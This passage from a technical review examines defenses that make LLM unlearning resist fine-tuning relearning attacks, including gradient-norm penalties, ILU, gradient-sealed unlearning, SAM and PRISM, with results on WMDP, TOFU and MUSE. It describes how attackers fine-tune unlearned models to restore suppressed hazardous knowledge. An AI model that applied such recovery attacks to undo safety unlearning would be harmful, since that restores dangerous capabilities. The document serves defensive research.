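Minimizing the penalty requires its own gradient. Each weight can affect every entry of $g_f$, so the derivative with respect to weight $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\,\lambda\sum_j g_j^2 = 2\lambda\sum_j H_{ij}\,g_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla\big(\lambda\lVert g_f\rVert^2\big) = 2\lambda H g_f.$$

The Hessian $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights. That is too many to store in practice, but training needs only the product of $H$ with one vector.

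Automatic differentiation gives this product exactly. The developer computes the gradient, makes a copy $v$ that the software treats as constant, takes the dot product $g_f\cdot v$, and differentiates it with respect to the weights. The result is $Hv$, which equals $Hg_f$ because $v$ is a copy of $g_f$, and this is half the gradient of the squared norm. Kwa's post includes this version. The software differentiates through the first gradient computation, so it must keep that computation's intermediate results in memory until the second one finishes.

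Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoid second derivatives with an approximation. They move the weights a short distance $r$ along the unit vector $v = g/\lVert g\rVert$ and compute the gradient again there:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + r v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{r}$$

Multiplying by $2\lambda\lVert g_f\rVert$ gives the gradient of the squared penalty. The distance $r$ has to be small for the approximation to hold, but if it is too small, the two gradients become nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. This can be a problem for language models, which are often trained in 16-bit formats with only two or three significant digits.

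The second gradient doubles the computation, as *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) points out. The developer also has to store the first gradient while computing the second, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each. The layer-wise method saves time by penalizing only a few chosen layers. The drawback for a defender is that the gradient can stay large in the other layers.

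Sampling noise makes the squared length of a small batch's gradient larger, on average, than that of the gradient over the whole forget set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which uses a squared gradient for another purpose, corrects this bias by multiplying gradients from two separate batches.

Zhao and his co-authors trained image classifiers with a penalty on the gradient of the training loss, because flat minima tend to generalize better. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, the penalty lowered the error of one large network from 18.99 to 16.02 percent. Their loss and penalty could both be small at the same weights, whereas unlearning requires the forget loss to stay high while its gradient becomes small.

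### What a minimizer can find

The gradient can be zero on a plateau, where the forget loss is high and flat in every direction; at a saddle point, where the loss is level at that point but falls away in some directions; or at a minimum, where the model still has all the knowledge. The penalty is the same at all three. A trained model usually starts near the minimum because training on the forget data lowered the loss, so without a suppression term the developer could minimize the penalty and change almost nothing.

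Suppressing the knowledge first doesn't remove the problem. A small step of size $\eta$ against the penalty's gradient changes the forget loss, to first order, by

$$\Delta L_f = -2\eta\lambda\,g_f^\top H g_f.$$

If the forget loss curves upwards along its own gradient, the penalty lowers the loss and helps to restore the knowledge. If it curves downwards, the penalty raises the loss, as the suppression term does.

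The last layer always contributes upward curvature. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is that token's probability. A squared penalty on this derivative alone is $(1-p)^2$, which shrinks as the correct answer becomes more likely, so minimizing it pulls the model back towards that answer. The pull on the logit has size $2p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at about 0.30 when $p$ is one third and is only 0.002 when $p$ is one in a thousand. When the answer is deeply suppressed, the pull is therefore weak, and the penalty acts mainly on how the gradient passes back through the network.

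The two-weight model with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ shows both outcomes. Its squared gradient norm is

$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = (ab-1)^2(a^2+b^2).$$

The effect of minimizing this expression depends on the starting weights. At $(a,b) = (2,0)$, its gradient is $(4,-16)$, so gradient descent initially raises $b$ four times as fast as it lowers $a$. Small steps eventually lead to $ab = 1$, where the model gives the forgotten answer again. At $(0.1,0)$, the gradient is $(0.2,-0.002)$, so $a$ initially falls a hundred times as fast as $b$ rises. The weights then approach $(0,0)$, where the output is still 0, and the forget loss's gradient nearly vanishes.

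But $(0,0)$ is a saddle point. If someone moves both weights to 0.001, gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the loss to 0.18 in only about 70 steps, compared with one step from $(2,0)$. A plateau would protect better because the gradient would stay near zero after a small change to the weights.

The suppression term also has to be strong enough relative to the penalty. With gradient ascent as the suppression term and no retain term, the objective is $-L_f + \lambda\lVert g_f\rVert^2$, and its gradient is

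$$-g_f + 2\lambda H g_f.$$

In a direction where $H$ multiplies a vector by a curvature $h$, the gradient of the combined objective equals $-(1-2\lambda h)$ times the forget gradient. Once $h$ exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$, the sign flips and training makes the model relearn in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens at any curvature above 5. So a developer can't get more resistance to relearning just by increasing $\lambda$.

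### Invariant unlearning

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this conflict by taking the penalized gradient from an unrelated task. Its method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), is for a developer who expects customers to fine-tune an unlearned model for ordinary work.

They took the penalty from invariant risk minimization, a technique for learning from several datasets, called environments, at once. It looks for an internal representation for which one and the same final layer is optimal in every environment. The practical version of *Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the final layer with a fixed number, $w = 1$, that multiplies all the model's outputs. It then penalizes the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. With a single dataset $D$, the ILU objective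 is

$$\min_\theta\; L_u(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w\,z_\theta;\,D)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $L_u$ is an existing unlearning objective with its retain term, $z_\theta$ stands for the model's logits, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss on $D$. By default $D$ is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

The penalty therefore applies to the derivative of the loss on mathematics problems with respect to the single number $w$. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this derivative small, but the derivative is not taken with respect to those weights, and it is not the forget gradient.

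For a language model the derivative has a simple form. If the correct token is $y$, and token $k$ has logit $z_k$ and probability $p_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y.$$

This derivative is the average logit under the model's own prediction minus the logit of the correct token. If there are two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 88 and 12 percent. The derivative is $-0.24$ when the first token is correct and $1.76$ when the second is. These values average to zero if the first token is correct 88 percent of the time, so the penalty is zero when the model's overall confidence matches its accuracy.

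Multiplying all logits by a positive number changes a model's confidence but not its ranking of the tokens. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) treats a zero derivative of the loss with respect to this multiplier as the condition that no other multiplier would lower the loss. A model can meet this condition on mathematics problems and still have a large gradient with respect to its weights, both on those problems and on forget data. A small penalty based on this derivative therefore doesn't limit how fast the model can relearn.

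Studies of invariant risk minimization give more reasons for doubt. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that the penalty can be close to zero even when the predictions are not invariant. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that, for one example in one environment, the method multiplies the ordinary gradient by a coefficient that can be negative, so training can alternate between learning and unlearning the example. For a two-way classifier, the penalty on one example is zero when the correct class has a probability of 50 percent, and it approaches zero again as that probability approaches 100 percent. Below about 78 percent, the penalty pushes the probability towards 50 percent.

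The case for ILU therefore depends on its experiments. Wang and colleagues unlearned WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model until its accuracy on the new task levelled off. The tasks were GSM8K and five others not used in unlearning: sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, resolving pronouns, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting duplicate questions. In a separate test, they fine-tuned for one pass on 60 samples of the forget set. The table shows their results, converted to percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The column for unseen tasks averages the five tasks, each measured at three points during fine-tuning.

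| Method | After unlearning | Fine-tuned on unseen tasks | Fine-tuned on forget data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 46 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 43 | 50 |

The original model scored 64 percent. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks restored most of what RMU had suppressed, but with ILU the score rose by only about 3 points. The model learned the new tasks about as well with ILU as without it, averaging 82.3 and 82.4 percent respectively over all six. ILU's benefit was smaller for NPO, and 4 points of the difference were there before any fine-tuning.

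ILU protected less well against fine-tuning on the forget data, so it works best when relearning is accidental. The score of RMU with ILU rose by 14 points after one pass over 60 samples. Sharpness-aware minimization, which *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies to unlearning, limited the rise to 6 points with RMU and 2 with NPO.

Wang and colleagues also tried the forget set itself as $D$, which gave less resistance than GSM8K. They suggest that the penalty conflicts with the unlearning objective, because a model can become stationary on forget data by getting better at it. Suppression leaves the model confident in wrong answers, which makes the derivative $\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$ large and positive, and raising the correct token's logit is one way to shrink it.

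Using three datasets in the penalty did no better than using GSM8K alone. With NPO, using the three datasets also cut the MMLU score from 56.7 to 51.7 percent. The usable range of $\lambda$ was narrow, because values above 0.1 could weaken the unlearning and 0.05 gave little protection.

To explain the resistance, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine between the weight change made by unlearning and the change made by later fine-tuning. After NPO it was $-0.41$, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. After ILU it was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning change. These measurements describe how the weights moved, but don't explain why a penalty on one multiplier should cause it. Training on mathematics problems during unlearning might itself have helped, and a run with GSM8K as ordinary retain data would separate that effect from the penalty's.

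ILU also gave uneven protection against relearning other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to resolve pronouns after it had unlearned a set of BBC news articles with NPO. Its score for word-for-word recall rose from 2.5 to 57.3, almost the 58.4 it had before unlearning. With ILU, that score stayed at 0, but a score for knowledge of the articles' content still reached 48.7, compared with 65.0 without ILU.

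The method is slower than plain unlearning. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, NPO took 15 minutes and NPO with ILU took 118. A method that simulates relearning during training took 7,442 minutes to reach the same average resistance to the six tasks.

### Sealing the gates

Li, Wang and colleagues regard second derivatives as too costly and replace the norm penalty with a condition on activations that ordinary training can enforce. Their gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU) acts on the feedforward layers of a transformer. In Llama and Qwen models, each channel of such a layer computes $\phi(u)$ times another linear function of the layer's input $h$. The number $u = w\cdot h$ is the input to the channel's gate, with gate weights $w$, and $\phi$ is the SiLU function,

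$$\phi(u) = u\,\sigma(u), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for the gate weights is $c\,\phi'(u)\,h$, where $c$ collects the factors from the rest of the network. The derivative is

$$\phi'(u) = \sigma(u) + u\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u)).$$

| Gate input $u$ | $\phi(u)$ | $\phi'(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
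| −2 | −0.238 | −0.091 |
| −4 | −0.072 | −0.053 |
| −9 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

A strongly negative gate input $u$ makes the derivative $\phi'(u)$ small, so the gate weights barely change. The channel's other weights barely change either, because their gradients contain $\phi(u)$, which also approaches zero. But as $u$ decreases, the derivative crosses zero near $u = -1.28$, reaches about $-0.10$ near $-2.4$, and then approaches zero again. Pushing a gate input from $-1.3$ to $-4$ therefore increases the derivative's magnitude, so a useful threshold has to lie well below $-2.4$.

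Closing every gate would ruin the model, so GSU first looks for the gates that relearning is likely to use:

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the original model $\theta_o$ on the forget set $D_f$. Li, Wang and colleagues used 100 updates in their detailed analyses. The copy, $\theta_{\text{la}}$, shows what learning this material does to the network.

2. Feed the same text to both models and score each channel $j$ in layer $\ell$ by how much its gate input rose:

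$$r_{\ell j} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\text{ReLU}\big(u^i_{\ell j}(\theta_{\text{la}}) - u^i_{\ell j}(\theta_o)\big)\right]$$

Here $i$ runs over the tokens of the answer. Only rises count, because the aim is to push gate inputs down. ReLU comes before the average, so a fall at one token can't cancel a rise at another. In a two-token answer, a channel that rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at the other scores 0.5 instead of 0.

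3. Add up the scores in each layer and divide by the total size of that layer's original gate inputs, so that layers with larger numbers have no advantage. Keep the few layers with the highest totals and, within them, the highest-scoring channels. For Qwen3.5-2B this meant four layers and 5 percent of the channels in each, 1,232 in all. These form the set $\mathcal{G}$.

4. Throw the copy away and return to $\theta_o$. The trial run contributes the list of gates and none of its weight changes.

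5. Penalize every selected gate input that lies above a negative threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{seal}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f,\;(\ell,j)\sim\mathcal{G}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\text{ReLU}^2\big(u^i_{\ell j}(\theta)-\tau\big)\right]$$

The downward push on a gate input $u$ is $2(u-\tau)$ above the threshold $\tau$ and zero below it. Li, Wang and colleagues used $\tau = -4$ for Qwen3.5-2B and $\tau = -9$ for Llama-3.2-1B.

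6. Train all the weights on the sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{GSU}}(\theta) = L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \lambda_s L_{\text{seal}}(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

Unlike the norm penalty, the seal loss cannot be made small just by keeping the knowledge intact, because the selected gates are mostly open at the original weights and the loss is large there. A model could still reduce the loss by storing the knowledge in other channels, which is one reason the objective also needs the suppression term.

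The seal is also local. A gate weight with no gradient does not change, but its input $h$ comes from earlier layers, and fine-tuning those layers can raise $u$ again. Proposition 3.1 limits the gain from one small step and does not cover this case.

### How well GSU resists relearning

Li, Wang and colleagues tested GSU on TOFU with models that had not been trained on 20 of its fictional authors. For each author, they gave ten questions to the defender and ten different ones to the attacker, who fine-tuned all the weights for ten epochs. Their main score is the highest extraction strength at any checkpoint that kept at least 90 percent of the reference utility. The table gives it in percent, and lower is better.

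| Model | No defense | NPO | ILU | GSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.08 | 47.06 | 30.52 | 27.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.75 | 4.42 | 4.47 | 3.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.68 | 95.80 | 87.12 | 86.17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.84 | 5.74 | 5.95 | 5.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.12 | 64.99 | 61.86 | 59.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.53 | 98.86 | 98.80 | 98.39 |

GSU beats NPO and ILU in every row, but often only slightly, and it gives no real protection on the two largest models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scores far worse than with no defense.

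The utility requirement causes some of these jumps. For Llama-3.2-3B with GSU, extraction strength reached 19.89 percent by the fifth epoch, slightly above the undefended model's 19.41, but by then the attack had damaged the model. The headline score of 3.77 must therefore come from a very early checkpoint, before utility fell too far. On Llama-3.1-8B, the undefended model may instead have lost utility before it had learned as much. A method's score can improve a great deal because utility crosses the 90 percent line earlier or later.

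When the defender had the attacker's exact questions, GSU did better at first. On Qwen3.5-9B, extraction strength after five epochs was 45.08 percent with GSU, compared with 90.92 percent for the undefended model. With GSU it reached 96.11 percent at a later epoch while utility was still acceptable, so the defense delayed relearning by a few epochs.

For WMDP, Li, Wang and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, which already knows the material, and gave the defender and attacker different documents. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology questions was 34.13 percent with GSU, 34.83 with RMU, 39.98 with ILU and 65.36 for the undefended model. The difference between GSU and RMU is about 9 questions out of 1,273, which could be due to chance. RMU did better than GSU on the other two biology measures, the average over early checkpoints and the best score at acceptable utility. On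 cybersecurity, GSU had the lowest accuracy after 125 steps, at 30.23 percent, compared with 31.08 for NPO and 43.83 for the undefended model.

RMU's score here is hard to reconcile with other experiments. Wang and colleagues brought an RMU model back to 64 percent with 60 samples, and Deeb and Roger also recovered most of what RMU had suppressed. The attack in the GSU test was probably too weak to distinguish the methods, perhaps because of its low learning rate. A defense that matches RMU in such a test may therefore fail against a stronger attack.

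### What the seal contributes

Li, Wang and colleagues tested GSU on Qwen3.5-2B with parts of the method removed or changed. Averaged over the first five epochs of the attack, extraction strength was 4.17 percent with full GSU, 4.96 without the seal loss, 5.03 without the suppression term and 5.22 with the seal on randomly chosen gates. Without retain data, the model's utility fell to zero. The seal therefore helps, provided that it acts on the right gates and is combined with the suppression term.

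But the seal may not work by slowing relearning. The table follows extraction strength, in percent, from release to the end of the attack.

| Method | At release | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 6.02 | 6.66 | 6.87 | 0.85 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimization | 4.73 | 5.10 | 5.53 | 0.80 |
| GSU without the seal loss | 4.61 | 5.32 | 5.75 | 1.14 |
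| GSU | 3.38 | 4.71 | 5.38 | 2.00 |

GSU has the lowest score throughout, but its score also rises fastest. The seal's advantage falls from 1.23 points at release to 0.38 after ten epochs. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap narrows and that the curves do not establish slower learning. On these numbers, the seal mainly strengthened the initial suppression, and fine-tuning then undid most of that gain. The attack was also very weak, since it raised the undefended model's score by less than one point.

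Measurements of the gates agree with this. Most of the gates that GSU was supposed to seal were still open, with only 3.7 percent of gate inputs on the defender's questions below the threshold of $-4$, up from 0.4 percent. On the same questions, the average size of the SiLU derivative over the selected gates fell by about 24 percent, from 0.399 to 0.302. It fell by 23 percent on the attacker's questions and 11 percent on retain data.

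A reduction of this size should matter little to the attacker, because the attack used a version of Adam, which largely cancels any constant shrinkage of a weight's gradient. The selected gates also make up less than 1 percent of the model's feedforward channels. In the earlier experiment on blocking updates, stopping all learning through 10 percent of the channels in every layer removed only about a quarter of the gain.

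The gates also reopened during the attack. After ten epochs, the average derivative on the attacker's questions had risen from 0.308 to 0.374, most of the way back to the original 0.400, and the share of inputs below the threshold had dropped from 3.3 to 0.6 percent. The model without the seal loss still ended higher, at 0.419.

The comparisons are biased towards GSU in ways that are hard to correct for. Li, Wang and colleagues chose the GSU settings for these analyses using results on the attacker's questions, but kept the other methods at their default settings. They describe the analyses as development-stage diagnostics. In the main TOFU results, they selected GSU settings separately for each measure. Every curve comes from a single run. The attacker's questions also concern the same 20 authors as the defender's, so the tests do not show whether the selected gates would matter for people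 the defender had not considered.

Models with GSU could still learn other things. After two epochs of fine-tuning on economics, three GSU models had validation losses within 0.005 of their undefended counterparts'. Li, Wang and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B. Extraction strength reached 5.06 percent with GSU and 6.50 percent without a defense. This gap of 1.44 points was close to the 1.49 points measured when they attacked without the economics fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning hardly weakened the protection in this one run.

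## Flattening the loss around the unlearned weights

A gradient norm penalty reduces the gradient at the released weights, but the attacker's first training step moves the model away from those weights. In the two-weight model, a tiny move away from the saddle point at $(0,0)$ lets relearning begin. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also takes nearby weights into account. It was developed to help models generalize better by finding weights around which the loss stays low. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues apply SAM to unlearning to keep the knowledge suppressed even if someone changes the weights slightly.

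### The worst change within a radius

Let $L_{\text{sup}}$ again be the suppression term, such as gradient ascent or NPO. Fan and colleagues set up the problem as

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\rho} L_{\text{sup}}(\theta+\delta) + \alpha\,L_r(\theta)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is the largest length it may have. The inner maximum stands in for the attacker, on the assumption that the relearning loss is exactly $-L_{\text{sup}}$. This holds for gradient ascent, whose objective is $-L_f$, but not for NPO or RMU.

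Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would take a separate optimization at every step. SAM approximates it from a single gradient:

1. Compute the gradient $s = \nabla L_{\text{sup}}(\theta)$ on some forget data.
2. Move the weights by $\delta = \rho\,s/\lVert s\rVert$, which weakens the suppression fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position, $\tilde{s} = \nabla L_{\text{sup}}(\theta+\delta)$.
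4. Return to $\theta$, compute the retain gradient $g_r$ there, and update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\tilde{s} + \alpha g_r)$.

Steps need three gradients each, while ordinary unlearning with a retain term needs two, so each one should take about 50 percent longer. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, timed NPO with a retain term at 7.7 seconds per step and NPO with SAM at 11.1.

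In the two-weight model, the forget loss is 0.5 at both $(2,0)$ and $(0.1,0)$, so the two points are equally good under gradient ascent alone. With SAM and $\rho = 0.1$, the perturbation raises $b$ to 0.1 in both cases. From $(2,0)$, this raises the output to 0.2 and lowers the forget loss to 0.32. From $(0.1,0)$, the output rises only to 0.01 and the loss stays at about 0.49. The point $(0.1,0)$ is therefore better under SAM, and relearning through $b$ is slower there.

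### From the worst case to the gradient norm

For a small radius, a first-order expansion gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\rho} L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\rho}\delta\cdot\nabla L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert.$$

The last step holds because the worst $\delta$ has length $\rho$ and points along the gradient. To first order, SAM therefore adds a penalty of $\rho$ times the unsquared gradient norm.

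SAM gets the gradient of this penalty from the same finite difference that Zhao and colleagues used:

$$\nabla L(\theta+\rho v) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + \rho H v,$$

where $v$ is the unit vector along the gradient, $H$ is here the Hessian of $L$, and $\rho H v$ is the gradient of the penalty. The update ignores the fact that $\delta$ itself depends on $\theta$, but this only adds an error of order $\rho^2$.

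Where SAM's penalized objective is stationary, $\nabla L = -\rho H v$, so the two terms can cancel without either being zero. The formula therefore doesn't imply Fan and colleagues' conclusion that SAM drives $Hv$ towards zero and so reduces curvature.

With gradient ascent, the objective becomes $-L_f + \rho\lVert g_f\rVert$, which penalizes the norm of the forget gradient itself. The penalty still conflicts with suppression, but less severely. If the forget loss has curvature $h$ along its gradient, the update reverses and starts to restore the knowledge once $h$ exceeds $\lVert g_f\rVert/\rho$, because the perturbation then overshoots the minimum along that direction and reaches a point where the gradient has the opposite sign. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a gradient of length 1, the update reverses when the curvature exceeds 100.

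The radius is very small compared with how far real fine-tuning moves the weights. Fan and colleagues use $\rho = 0.01$, measured over all the perturbed weights together. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, an attacker's first Adam step moves each weight by about $10^{-5}$. Over seven billion weights, that adds up to a length of 0.84, more than 80 times the radius. A change of length 0.01 spread evenly over the same weights would alter each by about $10^{-7}$, and rounding would erase most of it in 16-bit training. So any protection against real fine-tuning has to come from flatness that extends well beyond the radius, which the min-max problem doesn't require.

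### Which gradient becomes small

SAM flattens the unlearning objective, while the attacker descends the forget loss. On a single answer, the NPO gradient is $-W g_f$, with the damping weight $W = 2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, so the penalty is

$$\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}\rVert = \rho\,W\,\lVert g_f\rVert.$$

Since $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers, $W$ can become tiny after modest changes to each token's probability. Suppose every token of a 100-token passage has become half as likely, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $r^\beta = 2^{-10}$ and $W$ is about 0.002. If the forget gradient has length 5, the NPO gradient has length 0.01. The developer penalizes the NPO gradient, but the attacker fine-tunes with the much larger forget gradient. Suppressing the passage further would shrink the penalty again without shrinking the gradient the attacker uses.

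The perturbation partly answers this objection. SAM divides the gradient by its length, so $W$ cancels:

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{-W g_f}{W\lVert g_f\rVert} = -\rho\,\frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert}.$$

SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction of a relearning step, however small the NPO gradient is. It then computes the NPO gradient, including $W$, at the perturbed weights. If the move makes the answer more likely, $W$ rises. With $\beta = 0.1$, an increase in $\log r$ from $-100$ to $-50$ raises $W$ from 0.00009 to 0.013, about 150 times. NPO alone nearly stops updating once the answer is unlikely, but NPO with SAM keeps updating if a short relearning step would make the answer likely again. The formula $L + \rho\lVert\nabla L\rVert$ understates this effect because $W$ grows almost exponentially with $\log r$.

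SAM does not require the forget gradient to be small. A model can also satisfy the SAM objective by suppressing the answer so strongly that a step of length $\rho$ makes no practical difference, and stronger suppression delays relearning only a little.

The cancellation also fails when a batch contains several answers, because each has its own $W$. If two answers have perpendicular forget gradients of equal length and weights of 0.5 and 0.005, the perturbation points almost entirely along the first gradient. Its cosine with the gradient of an attacker who trains on both answers is only 0.71. SAM therefore hardly tests the second answer, which is the more deeply suppressed one. With RMU, the perturbation moves activations away from the random target, which isn't necessarily the direction that restores the knowledge.

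### Other ways to smooth the objective

Fan and colleagues compare SAM with four alternatives. One is an explicit gradient penalty, $L_{\text{sup}} + \rho\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sup}}\rVert$, which is SAM's own first-order approximation. Curvature regularization penalizes the change in the gradient over a short distance $\mu$ along its own direction:

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sup}}(\theta+\mu v) - \nabla L_{\text{sup}}(\theta)\rVert$$

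Random smoothing minimizes the average of $L_{\text{sup}}(\theta+\delta)$ over Gaussian noise $\delta$, which the experiments estimate from three samples per step. The first-order terms cancel in the average, leaving approximately

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\,H,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\text{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Random smoothing therefore doesn't penalize the gradient at all. Nor does the noise resemble relearning, since with seven billion weights only about one part in 84,000 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction.

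Weight averaging leaves the objective alone and averages the weights from several moments in training, here every five steps from step 100 onwards.

### Relearning results on WMDP and MUSE

Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 samples of the forget set, averaging over five random draws. The table shows their scores converted to percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning lasts one epoch, except in the last column.

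| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
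| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 59 |

SAM gives the best or joint best protection for NPO in every column, but it only delays relearning. One pass over 60 samples brought the model back to 55 percent, while three passes over 20 samples, the same total number of training examples, brought it only to 41 percent. Here, more data helps an attacker more than longer training does.

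The explicit gradient penalty did worse than SAM, at 57 percent compared with 41 after three epochs. This gap suggests that SAM does more than shorten the gradient. SAM also tests the objective at a distance, where $W$ can rise, which may account for the difference. But the comparison doesn't settle this, because the search for the penalty's strength ran from 1 to 10, whereas the first-order formula would match SAM at 0.01.

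SAM helped RMU least. This fits the argument about gradients, since RMU's objective is least closely connected to the forget loss. Another explanation, from Fan and colleagues, is that RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, while the attacker can change all 32. In a further test, perturbing layers 1 to 7 made RMU more resistant to relearning than perturbing only the three layers it trains.

After one pass over 60 samples, accuracy rose by 29 points for NPO with SAM and 26 for RMU with SAM, far more than the 2 and 6 points in the matching test by Wang and colleagues. How far 60 samples move the weights depends on the learning rate and batch size, so neither result is much evidence about other attacks.

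A second test used MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, which covers Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It scores verbatim recall and knowledge of the content separately, from 0 to 100. On the books, the original model scored 99.6 for verbatim recall and 58.3 for knowledge. NPO lowered both scores to zero, with or without SAM. Relearning then raised verbatim recall to 67.5 after NPO alone and 58.4 after NPO with SAM, and knowledge to 45.3 and 38.3. On the news articles, verbatim recall returned to 56.6 after NPO alone and 51.5 after NPO with SAM, close to the original 58.3. The paper is inconsistent about how much data these attacks used, giving 75 to 125 samples in the text and 200 to 600 in a figure caption.

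A larger radius gives more protection against relearning but reduces utility. On the books data, raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered verbatim recall after relearning from 58.4 to 53.0 and utility before the attack from 35.5 to 23.9. With $\rho = 0.001$, verbatim recall after relearning was 70.9, slightly higher than without SAM.

Fan and colleagues also plot the forget loss around each unlearned model, and it is visibly flatter with SAM or any of the alternatives. The plots use the ordinary prediction loss, so smoothing the NPO objective seems to have smoothed the forget loss too. But the plots only vary the weights along two random directions, which are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the path an attacker takes.

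### PRISM

Yan and colleagues combine SAM with two other components in a method called PRISM. They first train a small classifier to recognize unwanted material from the model's activations. During unlearning, they add a loss that falls as the classifier comes to rate the forget data as harmless. They apply SAM to the sum of this loss and NPO, then remove the part of the resulting gradient that lies along the retain gradient:

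$$\tilde{s}_\perp = \tilde{s} - \frac{\tilde{s}\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

A step along $-\tilde{s}_\perp$ leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. The training step then adds the retain gradient back separately, so the model still learns from the retain data.

Their argument for resistance to relearning uses the same formula, $L + \rho\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, and has the same gap. Here $\nabla L$ comes from the NPO and classifier losses, whose gradients can become small because the model has satisfied those objectives, whether or not the forget gradient also shrinks.

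The table gives scores on the MUSE books after 100 steps of fine-tuning on forget data. Before unlearning, the model scored 99.7 for verbatim recall, 45.9 for knowledge and 69.4 for utility.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain term | 17.6 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 15.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 |
| PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |
| PRISM without SAM | 16.7 | 32.3 | 60.5 |
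| PRISM without projection | 15.7 | 29.1 | 58.4 |
| PRISM without classifier | 11.1 | 41.0 | 62.5 |
| PRISM without classifier or projection | 17.7 | 32.6 | 60.3 |

Adding only SAM to NPO made little difference in this test, with verbatim recall no lower than with NPO and a retain term (last row). PRISM did reduce verbatim recall, but it needed both SAM and the projection to do so. Knowledge of the books returned to about the same level with PRISM as with NPO, so the model had relearned much of the content even where it couldn't recite the text.

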